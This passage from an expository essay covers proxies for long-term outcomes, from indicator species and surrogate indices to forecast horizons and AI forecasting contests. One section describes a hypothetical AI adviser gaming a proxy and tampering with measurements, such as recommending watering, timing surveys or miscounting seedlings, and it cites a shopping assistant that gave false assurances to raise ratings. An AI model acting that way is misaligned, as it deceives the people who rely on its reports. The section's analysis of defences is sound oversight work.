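Ecologists use the presence or numbers of an indicator species as a sign of something harder to measure. Many lichens die when the air contains a lot of sulphur dioxide, so a survey of lichens gives a rough map of pollution. The link is weaker when a few species have to represent all the others in a region. In 2000, Sandy Andelman and William Fagan used three American databases to test schemes that choose land for conservation based on a few such species. Few of the schemes protected significantly more of the other species than schemes based on the same number of species picked at random.

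Ecosystem indicators summarise many species at once. The 22 indicators that Olsen and colleagues used to test their marine model include the catch as a share of total biomass, the proportion of commercial species whose numbers are low, and the mean trophic level, which is the average position in the food chain. This average can be calculated for everything in the sea or only for what boats catch. The catch version is easier to calculate because ports already record landings, and many reports on the state of the oceans have used it as a proxy for the full version. In 2010, Trevor Branch and colleagues found that the two often moved in different directions. Fishers respond to prices and regulations as well as to the supply of fish, so the average for the catch can change even when the ecosystem has not.

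Early-warning signals are meant to show that an ecosystem is close to collapse. The idea is that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the simplest model, a population's distance from its normal level, *x*, changes from year to year like this:

*x*_(t+1) = *φ* · *x*_t + random shock

Here *φ* is the share of a disturbance that remains after a year. If the shocks have variance *σ*², the population's variance is *σ*² / (1 − *φ*²). When *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.3*σ*² to 5.3*σ*², and the correlation between one year and the next rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Ecologists can look for both changes without knowing where the tipping point is.

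Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested this on a whole lake and published the results in 2011. They gradually added largemouth bass until the food web changed, and warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But they knew that a change was coming because they were causing it. Sarah Burthe and colleagues looked for the same signals in 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species in 2016, with much worse results. They counted every case in which variance rose, abundance reached a turning point, or both:

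| What happened | Share of 170 cases |
|---|---|
| Variance rose and a turning point followed | 9% |
| A turning point came without a rise in variance | 38% |
| Variance rose but no turning point followed | 53% |

The signal came before only about one turning point in five, and about six in seven signals were false alarms. Some turning points probably had sudden outside causes, which the theory does not cover. For example, a storm can flatten a forest that was recovering well from small disturbances.

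### A proxy that improved while patients died

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Doctors first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats had decreased to continue it or take a placebo. The early sign, fewer extra beats, had therefore improved in every patient before the comparison began.

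Results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, appeared in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and those effects killed more people than suppressing them saved.

A treatment can improve a proxy that correlates with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox ("surrogate" is their word for a proxy). A strong correlation is therefore not enough to show that a proxy can stand in for the outcome.

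In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Let *W* be the treatment, *S* the proxy and *Y* the late outcome. Prentice's criterion is

*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*,

which means that once we know the proxy, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. The heart drugs failed this condition, because a patient with few extra beats was in more danger if a drug was the reason.

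*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits the criterion into two requirements. The whole effect of the treatment on the late outcome must pass through the proxy, and nothing unmeasured may influence both the proxy and the outcome. Unmeasured soil depth, for example, could violate the second requirement in a study of trees. Deep soil helps seedlings survive and old trees grow, so survival and later growth would go together even if neither affected the other.

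### The surrogate index

A single proxy rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. For the replanting decision, their method would work like this:

1. Take old records of plots where foresters measured both the early signs and the carbon stored in year 40. These records need not say which treatment each plot received.
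2. Use them to build a formula that predicts carbon in year 40 from the early signs. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Plant the new options in a trial, measure the same early signs, and put them into the formula.
4. Compare the options' average predictions.

If *X* stands for what foresters know about a plot before planting, such as its soil, the index is

*μ*(*s*, *x*) = average of *Y* in the old records, for plots with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*.

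The difference between the options' average predictions equals the real difference in outcomes if three assumptions hold. In the table, *P* says whether a plot belongs to the old records or the new trial, and *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are the outcomes the same plot would have under each option:

| Assumption | In symbols | What it means on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) given *X*, in the new trial | Among plots with the same soil, neither species gets the better ones |
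| Surrogacy | *W* ⊥ *Y* given *S* and *X*, in the new trial | Plots with the same soil and the same early signs will store equal carbon, whichever species grows there |
| Comparability | *P* ⊥ *Y* given *S* and *X* | The same early signs lead to as much carbon in the new plots as in the old ones |

Randomly assigning species to plots satisfies the first assumption. Athey and colleagues point out that these data alone can't show that the other two are wrong, because the old records lack the treatment and the new trial lacks the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for cases where something unmeasured affects both the early signs and the outcome.

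Suppose that in the old records, every 10 percentage points of seedling survival go with 4 more tonnes of carbon per hectare in year 40. In the new trial, species A survives 20 points better than species B. The index therefore puts A ahead by

20 × (4 / 10) = 8 tonnes.

But a pest that attacks trees after about 20 years will cause A to lose an average of 15 tonnes. Seedling survival in year 5 doesn't reflect this loss. A's real advantage is 8 − 15 = −7 tonnes, so the agency would choose the worse species. A larger trial would only make the agency more certain of the 8-tonne estimate.

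The pest violates surrogacy, but the index could also be wrong for other reasons:

| What is wrong | Invented example | A's real advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 8 tonnes |
| A has an effect that survival misses | The pest costs A 15 tonnes | −7 tonnes |
| Something else caused both survival and carbon in the old records | Deep soil accounts for 3 of the 4 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| The old relationship no longer holds | Hotter summers halve the carbon that goes with each point of survival | 4 tonnes |

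More proxies can help with the second row of this table. If A's bark is thinner, and the old records show that plots of thin-barked trees lost more trees to pests, the agency can add bark thickness to the formula. That works only if the pest was already present when those old trees were growing.

### Tests against outcomes that people waited for

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 5,445 people in Riverside to the programme or to a control group and followed them for nine years. Averaged over the 36 quarters, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the later Riverside results, built an index from 13,725 people at three other sites, and checked how soon it would have given the right answer:

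| Early data used | Effect estimated by the index | Effect if the early average had simply continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to a result that took nine years to measure. The programme's effect faded over time, and the index allowed for this because it was fitted to data from the other sites on how well early jobs predict later ones.

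This test was easier than the agency's problem. The proxies were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the early quarters, and the outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, so employment in the first six made up a sixth of the outcome. The carbon in five-year-old seedlings is almost none of what the forest will hold at 40 years. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points. The comparability assumption failed their statistical test by a small amount, but the index still came close.

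A broader test gave less encouraging results. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the index to nine randomised trials in development economics, including cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya, with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. On average, the index estimates were little more than half of the true effect. Their standard errors were 52% as large as those of direct measurements, so they looked more precise even though they were further off on average.

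Bernard and colleagues attribute the error partly to missing proxies, since the index misses any effect that passes through something nobody measured. They suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This seems too optimistic for an agency that worries about harm, because the estimates were mostly too close to zero, an error that understates benefits but would also understate harms. The spread of individual errors was also larger than the average error, so some estimates were too high. These trials also favoured the method, because the records used to build each index came from the control group of the same trial. In eight of these trials, Rethink Priorities found that errors grew fairly gradually as predictions extended from 1 to 20 years ahead.

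### What technology companies have learned

Online platforms have the same problem over shorter periods and can test their proxies far more often. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied Netflix experiments that randomly gave users different versions of the service. They compared the decisions Netflix would have made after 14 days, using the surrogate index, with those it would have made after 63. The two agreed in about 95% of cases, and using the index would never have led Netflix to launch a change that turned out to be significantly harmful.

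The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the changes had no significant effect after 63 days, and someone who never launched anything would have been right about all of those. The index found 65% of the changes worth launching, and 79% of the changes it recommended were worth launching. Netflix can reasonably accept these errors because shorter tests let it try more ideas, but an agency with one slope cannot make up for a missed opportunity by running another test the next fortnight.

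An index can also beat a plain proxy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which customers should receive an offer. The index's estimates after the first month matched the effect on revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs, but listed exceptions. For example, Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts appearing on their screens, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Low-quality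 posts attract clicks immediately but drive people away slowly, so early click counts capture only the first effect.

The experts acknowledge a gap in their evidence that reversals are rare. Companies usually stop tests that start badly, so there are few long-run results for changes that looked harmful at first. The experts also found that an index works best for the kind of change it was built on. One built from tests of notifications can mislead a company that uses it to judge changes to a ranking algorithm. Similarly, an index built on spruce plantations may be a poor guide to oak. Finding out requires at least a few long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace them.

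### Algorithms that learn before the reward arrives

The surrogate index estimates the effect of a choice already made. A system that makes a series of choices has to keep choosing before the results of earlier ones are known, and it can use early signs to improve its next choice.

Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, a paper first released in 2018, use the example of an online shop that wants to recommend e-books that customers will finish within 90 days. How far a customer has read after one day is a proxy. They split the prediction into two parts:

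chance of outcome *y* for item *x* = sum over all proxy values *z* of *g*(*y* | *z*) × *h*(*z* | *x*)

Here *h* is the chance that item *x* produces proxy value *z*, and *g* is the chance that *z* leads to outcome *y*. The system can update *h* within a day, even for a new book. It can update *g* only after 90 days, but *g* is the same for every book, so the system can estimate it from old books. Suppose a new oak variety on the slope has an 80% chance of good survival in year 5. If 75% of old plots with good survival and 25% of those with poor survival became closed forest, a plot of the new variety has a predicted chance of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of becoming closed forest.

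The formula assumes that the item affects the outcome only through the proxy, which is essentially Prentice's requirement again. Let *D* be the number of predictions the system makes before the first outcome arrives, and *N* the number of items. Mann and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, the extra loss from having to learn grows roughly with *D* + *N*. Without the proxy, it can grow with *D* × *N*. For *D* = 100 and *N* = 50, these are 150 and 5,000, leaving out other factors in both formulas. This comparison is for the worst case, in which items arrive in an unhelpful order. When items come at random from a stable mix, learning without the proxy also scales with *D* + *N*.

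One test of the method used about 8,300 software projects on GitHub. The task was to predict whether each project would receive at least three updates in the next three weeks, with the number of updates in the first week as the proxy. After a sudden switch from quiet projects to busy ones, the systems that used the proxy recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than one that did not. In a test on an online marketplace, the simple version of the method did worse than a system that ignored the proxy when the mix of items changed slowly, because the proxy missed part of what affected the final outcome. A second version avoided this loss by adding a correction for each item. But it learns the correction from final outcomes, so it could not correct its predictions for a new tree species until the 2060s.

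Spotify uses a more flexible approach. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe an algorithm that recommends new podcasts and aims for high engagement over the following 60 days. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and sees results only for the ones it chooses, so it must sometimes try options it is unsure about. Theirs works in a daily cycle:

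1. From the complete 60-day records of older podcasts, it learns how engagement on early days relates to engagement on later ones.
2. For each new podcast, it combines this knowledge with the days of engagement seen so far, and obtains a range of plausible 60-day results.
3. For each user, it draws one plausible result at random for every podcast and recommends the podcast with the highest draw.
4. The next day it adds the new engagement data and narrows the ranges.

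A podcast with a wide range sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps trying it until the range narrows. Early signs only have to be informative here, and the algorithm remains uncertain about whatever they don't capture. In the theory, their usefulness is measured by how much information they carry about the final result. In the simplest case, where early and final results follow a bell curve, knowing the early result removes 81% of the variance in the final one if their correlation is 0.9, and 9% if it is 0.3.

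In a live test, using the early data brought significant benefits, and Spotify made the method a core part of its recommendations. The method assumes that people who receive a recommendation in different weeks respond alike, and that new podcasts come from the same distribution as old ones. Both assumptions are reasonable for podcasts over two months. But oaks planted in 2026 and 2046 will grow up in different climates, and nobody has thousands of complete 40-year records of comparable plantings.

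Some plans also continue long after the early measurements. The adviser might decide every few years which trees to thin, and its later decisions would affect the result too. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) presents a way to predict the long-run value of such a strategy from a short trial of it and complete records of older strategies. The new strategy may include actions nobody has tried before, as long as they lead to conditions that the old records cover. In simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging, the method predicted more accurately than earlier ones and could identify bad strategies sooner. It would not be able to predict the value of a thinning strategy that created a kind of forest absent from the records.

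### When the adviser knows the proxy

So far, the evidence linking the proxy to the outcome has come from records in which nobody was trying to improve the proxy for its own sake. That changes if the adviser has information that the agency will judge it by seedling survival in year 5, or if its developer trains it on that number.

Choosing the plan with the highest score causes part of the problem, even if the adviser is honest. Suppose the adviser compares 100 planting plans whose real values have a standard deviation of 3 tonnes of carbon, and the index adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 tonnes, and the best of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 tonnes, above the mean. Real differences account for only 3²/5², or 36%, of the variance in scores, so the winning plan is on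 average about 4.5 tonnes better than the mean. The other 8 tonnes are error. Comparing more plans increases both the real gain and the error.

An adviser that looks for ways to raise the score can do more damage. It could recommend watering the seedlings for five years, which would keep nearly all of them alive until the count but leave them with shallow roots and little resistance to drought once the watering stopped. High survival in the old records meant that the trees suited the site, but on this slope it would be a result of the watering. The adviser's choice would have broken comparability, even though the formula is the same.

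Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming. In an example from their industry, a company finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60 too. It then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 without giving anyone a reason to stay. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertisements, where clicks predict sales but stop doing so once advertisers write clickbait. Metric gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. The shopping assistant that learned to give false assurances about televisions was also improving a proxy, its users' immediate ratings.

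The adviser could also interfere with the measurement, which AI safety researchers call measurement tampering. It might schedule the survey for a wet spring, suggest replacing dead seedlings shortly before it, or write software that counts weeds as oaks. In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research published four datasets for testing whether a detector can distinguish real successes from cases in which tampering makes every measurement look good.

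Evaluators need different defences against gaming and tampering. If the adviser tampered with the seedling count, a forester who recounts the seedlings will get a different number. If it gamed the count by recommending watering, the recount will confirm that the seedlings are alive, but the agency will still draw the wrong conclusion about the forest's long-term prospects.

### Hidden, multiple and rotating proxies

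Keeping the proxy secret might not stop the adviser from aiming for it. Seedling survival is an obvious choice, and a model trained on the forestry literature could guess it. If the agency keeps rejecting plans that do badly on the hidden measure and sends the results back to the developer for training, later versions can also learn to do well on it without anyone naming it.

Hidden proxies are more useful for checking an adviser than for rewarding it. The agency could openly judge the adviser by seedling survival and also dig up a few seedlings to measure their roots. The root measurements would not affect any reward, because the check is useful only while the adviser gains nothing by passing it. If survival rises by 20 points but root depth does not improve, the agency has reason to look for something like the watering scheme.

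Using several proxies makes gaming harder, because a plan must do well on all of them. Athey and colleagues recommend this to counter clickbait and teaching to the test. For clickbait, they suggest measuring time spent on the website as well as clicks. Using several proxies helps most when they have different weaknesses. Watering would improve survival, height and leaf colour in year 5, so measuring all three gives little more protection against gaming by watering than measuring one.

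Rotating proxies means choosing at random what to measure each time. Suppose the agency has ten possible measurements and picks three after the planting is finished. A plan that looks good on only four of the ten has a 3% chance of looking good on all three, while a plan that looks good on eight has a 47% chance. Rotation therefore works well against an adviser that has found a way to look good on a few measurements, but much less well against one whose plan looks good on almost all of them and still fails to produce the distant outcome.

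Each additional proxy also needs its own evidence that it predicts the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues note that estimating an index purely from experiments takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components. An index of ten measurements would need at least ten, and few forestry agencies have that many 40-year trials. Experts at the workshop had also often seen people stop trusting an elaborate index when nobody could explain why it moved, and many companies prefer a simple one for that reason.

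Tampering is easier to prevent. The agency can have people who don't work with the adviser do the counting, choose the plots at random on the day, and keep the raw photographs. It can do this without knowing which trick to expect. An honest count is still useful as a trigger for changing the plan, even if it is a poor predictor of the outcome in year 40.

None of these precautions would reveal the pest that attacks species A after 20 years, because the adviser isn't hiding it and the young trees show no sign of it. The agency would have to look for older trees of species A in places where the pest already lives.

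## How far ahead does forecasting skill reach?

If the agency counted seedlings in year 5, it would still have to forecast the next 35 years. Whether anyone can forecast that far ahead depends on the subject. Astronomers can already give the time of an eclipse in 2066, but meteorologists can't say whether it will rain that day.

### The forecast horizon

*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines the forecast horizon as the time at which a forecast's accuracy falls below a threshold. To calculate it, somebody has to choose what to forecast, how to measure accuracy, and how much accuracy is enough. Petchey and colleagues want the people who will use a practical forecast to help make these choices before the modelling starts. An agency that only needs to know whether roots will hold the soil can accept a rougher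 forecast than a sawmill planning how much oak to buy. The same model could therefore have a horizon of 40 years for the agency and 10 for the sawmill.

One of their examples uses the Ricker model, a standard equation for a population with limited resources:

*N*_(t+1) = *N*_t × e^(*r*(1 − *N*_t/*K*))

Here *N*_t is the population in generation *t*, *r* is its growth rate, and *K* is the number the environment can support. When *r* is high, the population overshoots *K*, crashes and recovers in an irregular pattern. This pattern is chaotic, meaning that two populations that start almost equal soon diverge, although nothing in the equation is random.

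Petchey and colleagues ran the model once and treated the result as the truth, then ran it again with slightly wrong values and treated that as the forecast. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the two over a moving window of time. The correlation started close to 1 and was near 0 by generation 30 at the latest. They set the threshold for the horizon at 0.5, which they call arbitrary. The horizon became shorter when the forecaster was less certain of *r*, of the starting population, or of how fast the environment was changing. A better count of the starting population helped only if the forecaster also knew *r* fairly well. When chance births and deaths affected the true population, the horizon was very short, however well the forecaster knew everything else.

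A rule of thumb for chaotic systems shows how the horizon moves. An error that starts at *δ*₀ grows to about *δ*₀ · e^(*λt*), where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which nearby paths separate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches *Δ*, the largest error the user can accept. This gives

horizon = ln(*Δ*/*δ*₀) / *λ*.

For an invented population with *λ* = 0.2 per year:

| Error in the starting data | Largest acceptable error | Horizon |
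|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11.5 years |
| 1% | 50% | 19.6 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 23.0 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | 31.1 years |

Each tenfold improvement in the survey's accuracy adds only 11.5 years to the horizon. Halving *λ* would double every horizon in the table. If *λ* is negative, starting errors shrink over time, and only other kinds of error limit the forecast.

### What makes the error grow

Those other errors grow at different speeds. The figures below are invented, and each shows how far one error alone would put a forecast of the slope's biomass off:

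| Source of error | Example | After 5 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | The survey counts 10% too many seedlings, and crowding removes a tenth of the remaining excess each year | 6% | 0.1% |
| Drivers | Summers warm by 0.01 °C a year more than the model assumes, and each degree costs 20% of the biomass | 1% | 8% |
| Growth rate | Biomass grows by 3.5% a year, but the model uses 3% | 2% | 21% |
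| Model structure | The model leaves out a pest that kills 30% of the trees after 20 years | 0% | 30% |
| Chance | Each year brings a random gain or loss of about 2% | 4% | 13% |

Random gains and losses partly cancel, so the error they cause grows only with the square root of time (2% × √40 ≈ 13%). An error in the growth rate compounds, and leaving a process out of the model can cause no error until the year that process starts to matter.

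The seedling count causes the largest error at 5 years and the smallest at 40. An adviser could therefore do well in five-year tests because it has good data on the slope, even if its model has faults that will determine the error in its forecast for 2066.

### Slow variables and fast ones

Chance does less damage to a forecast when the variable changes slowly. In the simple model behind early-warning signals, *φ* is the share of a disturbance that remains after a year. If the forecaster knows *φ* and today's value, the correlation between the best forecast and the outcome *t* years later is *φ*^*t*. For a threshold *c*, the horizon is therefore ln *c* / ln *φ*:

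| Invented variable | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect numbers (*φ* = 0.5) | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Deer numbers (*φ* = 0.9) | 1 year | 3.4 years | 6.6 years |
| Soil carbon (*φ* = 0.98) | 5 years | 18 years | 34 years |

Real variables differ just as widely in how far ahead they can be predicted. Researchers kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for about eight years and sampled it 690 times. According to Petchey and colleagues, the plankton's population dynamics were predictable for only 15 to 30 days. For a slower variable, world population, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000. That was about 4% too high. The actual number was a little over 6.1 billion, and most of those people were already alive in 1980.

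A forecaster can sometimes predict further ahead by asking a broader question. Petchey and colleagues simulated a community of competing species and forecast it with a model that ignored evolution. When the species evolved, total biomass stayed predictable for longer than the abundance of a single species, possibly because some species increased when others declined. For the same reason, an adviser may be able to forecast whether the slope will have closed forest much further ahead than it can forecast how much of that forest will be oak.

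A naive baseline is also more accurate when the variable changes slowly. If soil carbon barely changes, a forecast of "the same as today" will be nearly right for decades, much as the long-run average was for the breeding birds. Accurate long-range forecasts are therefore evidence of an adviser's skill only if they beat the baseline. Otherwise they may just reflect how slowly the variable changes.

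A variable may also stop being slow when conditions change. Petchey and colleagues suggest that ecologists could express some forecast horizons in degrees of warming instead of years. A forecast that is useful up to 2 °C of warming would then stop being useful sooner if the valley warmed faster than expected.

### Experts who forecast 25 years ahead

Few people have made forecasts over decades that can be scored. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge. Other forecasts can depend on statistics that nobody reliably collects any more. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, however, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 once the last outcomes were known in 2022.

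In each of the two years, the forecasters considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries. They gave the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. They worked fast, at about a minute per country, and gave probabilities in steps of 10%. Fifteen people counted as experts on nuclear weapons and nine as experts on borders, and the researchers compared them with well-educated generalists. These are the average Brier scores:

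| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. This is a demanding baseline because no forecaster could have known that share in advance.

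Skill declined more slowly than the rising scores suggest. Over a longer period more countries have time to change, which makes the questions harder for everyone. A forecaster who knows only the base rate can expect a score of 0.02 when 2% of countries change, but 0.11 when 12% do. Comparing people with the baseline at each horizon is fairer. The nuclear experts' score was about a third of the baseline's at 10 years and half of it at 25. On borders, both groups scored about 64% of the baseline at 10 years and 88% at 25, so they had lost most of their lead.

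Tetlock and colleagues think the two subjects may differ because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering principles, while the causes of border changes are less clear. If so, an AI adviser's knowledge of how oak tolerates drought may stay useful longer than its knowledge of forestry budgets.

But the nuclear result depends on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests count each country at each horizon as a separate case, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, to give forecasters a chance of predicting well. And they could observe only one course of history. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better.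 If someone had used one by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on nuclear war over the 10- and 25-year periods against 0.73 for the non-experts (lower is better).

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to 100 years. In this projection, border forecasts stop being better than always saying 50% just after year 50, while the nuclear experts' forecasts remain better than that for the whole century. But anyone who knew the base rate could expect to do at least as well as someone who always said 50%. Compared with the base rate, border forecasts might lose their advantage soon after year 25.

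Forecasts for different periods can be checked against each other before the outcomes are known. If the risk of an event is constant and it has a 20% chance of happening within 5 years, its chance within 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it by less than constant risk implies for the longer periods, and the nuclear experts came closest to the implied figure. An evaluator can ask an AI adviser for the same series of forecasts today, but a gap is not always an error, because real risks can rise or fall over time.

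### Twenty years of trial results

Statistical forecasts provide a second record of long-range accuracy. Rethink Priorities measured how fast the surrogate index's errors grew with forecast distance in eight of the development trials on which Bernard and colleagues had tested it. The analysis compared predictions of the same result from different distances, such as the effect of deworming on income in year 10 predicted from two years of data or from six. Comparing predictions of different results could make long-range forecasting look easier than it is, because people may avoid long-range questions that look hard.

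After a correction for the index's tendency to underestimate benefits, the average squared error grew roughly linearly, by 0.0009 a year. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the outcome among untreated people. At that rate, the typical error is √(0.0009 × 20), or 0.13 standard deviations, at 20 years and, if the trend continues, 0.19 at 40 years. An effect of 0.2 is small by a common rule of thumb, so a 40-year forecast could easily miss a small effect or show one that does not exist.

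The growth rate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, which includes zero and values more than three times the estimate. Only one of the eight trials, on deworming in Kenya, lasted longer than 12 years, so the line beyond 12 years depends on that trial. There were too few data to detect a curve. Researchers may be more likely to keep following people when the early effects were large, and such trials may be unusually predictable. None of the trials was about an ecosystem.

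Rethink Priorities also shows how an evaluator could discount a distant forecast. Suppose that before seeing it, the evaluator expects no effect on average and thinks that true effects vary with a variance of 0.054, as they did in these trials. The forecast should then receive a weight of

0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009 × *t*),

where *t* is the number of years ahead. For 40 years this is 60%, so a forecast benefit of 10 tonnes of carbon would count as 6. With the upper end of the interval, 0.0031, the weight is 30% and the benefit counts as 3. The method is more useful than these particular numbers, which come from cash grants and health programmes.

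### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast events weeks or months ahead about as well as the best people do. In September 2026, they took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

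Every question in the spring round resolved between January and May. Metaculus asked, for example, how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The summer questions ran from May to August. None of these forecasts reached much further than four months ahead, far short of the 40 years needed for the slope.

A second comparison has a similar limit. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A system can enter the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the difference in dates grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters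 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but the new contest it calls for, with questions over different time horizons, would be useful whoever won.

Some of the skill may also come from other forecasters, because ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and shows participants the current price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. An adviser asked about a forest in 2066 has no market price to use.

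### From a short record to a long one

A good short-range record is evidence of long-range skill to the extent that both depend on the same knowledge. Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time. This is sensible advice for forecasting the next four months, but it could lead an adviser to recommend planting spruce in a valley that is becoming too dry for it.

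Forecasters with excellent records can also fail within months when the pace of change is unusual. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. A single miss like this is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

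Tetlock and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. In their data, forecasters who did better on 5-year forecasts seemed to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthened to 25 years. This makes a good early record encouraging, but the data cover only two topics and a few dozen people, which is too little to establish a rule.

Forecasts from the same adviser at several horizons would provide better evidence than a single score. In this invented example, skill is the percentage by which the adviser's error is smaller than the baseline's:

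| | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 60% | 56% | 53% |
| Adviser B | 60% | 43% | 31% |

A one-year test could not tell the two advisers apart, but by year 5 B's skill is clearly fading much faster. The agency could collect such data by asking both advisers today about 2027, 2029 and 2031 and archiving the answers, which it can score even after the developers have retired the models. It should also ask about the same events again as they approach, so that a change in question difficulty is not mistaken for a change in skill. Hindcasts with vintage models such as talkie could cover longer periods.

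Even a good curve has to be extended to reach 2066. If A loses 3% of its remaining skill each year, it will still be 18% better than the baseline at 40 years, but if it loses a fixed number of percentage points each year, it will be 7% worse. Both assumptions fit A's first five years almost perfectly, and in year 10 their predictions still differ by only about one percentage point.

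## Can frequent updating and short forecasts replace the long wait?

The agency could revise its forecast for 2066 every year. It would forecast one year ahead, visit the slope, correct its model and forecast again, which would give it 40 chances to notice a mistake instead of one. Ecologists have now tried this method, called iterative updating, on a large scale. AI safety researchers have proposed a related way to get honest long-range forecasts from AI systems.

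### One turn of the cycle

The cycle that Dietze and colleagues recommend works like this:

1. Forecast the next observation as a range, allowing for doubt about the present state, the model and the weather.
2. Make the observation.
3. Weigh the forecast against the observation, trusting the less uncertain one more.
4. Revise the estimate of the present state, and often the model's parameters too.
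5. Forecast again from the revised estimate.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule, with the forecast as the starting belief. If the errors in both numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, the rule becomes

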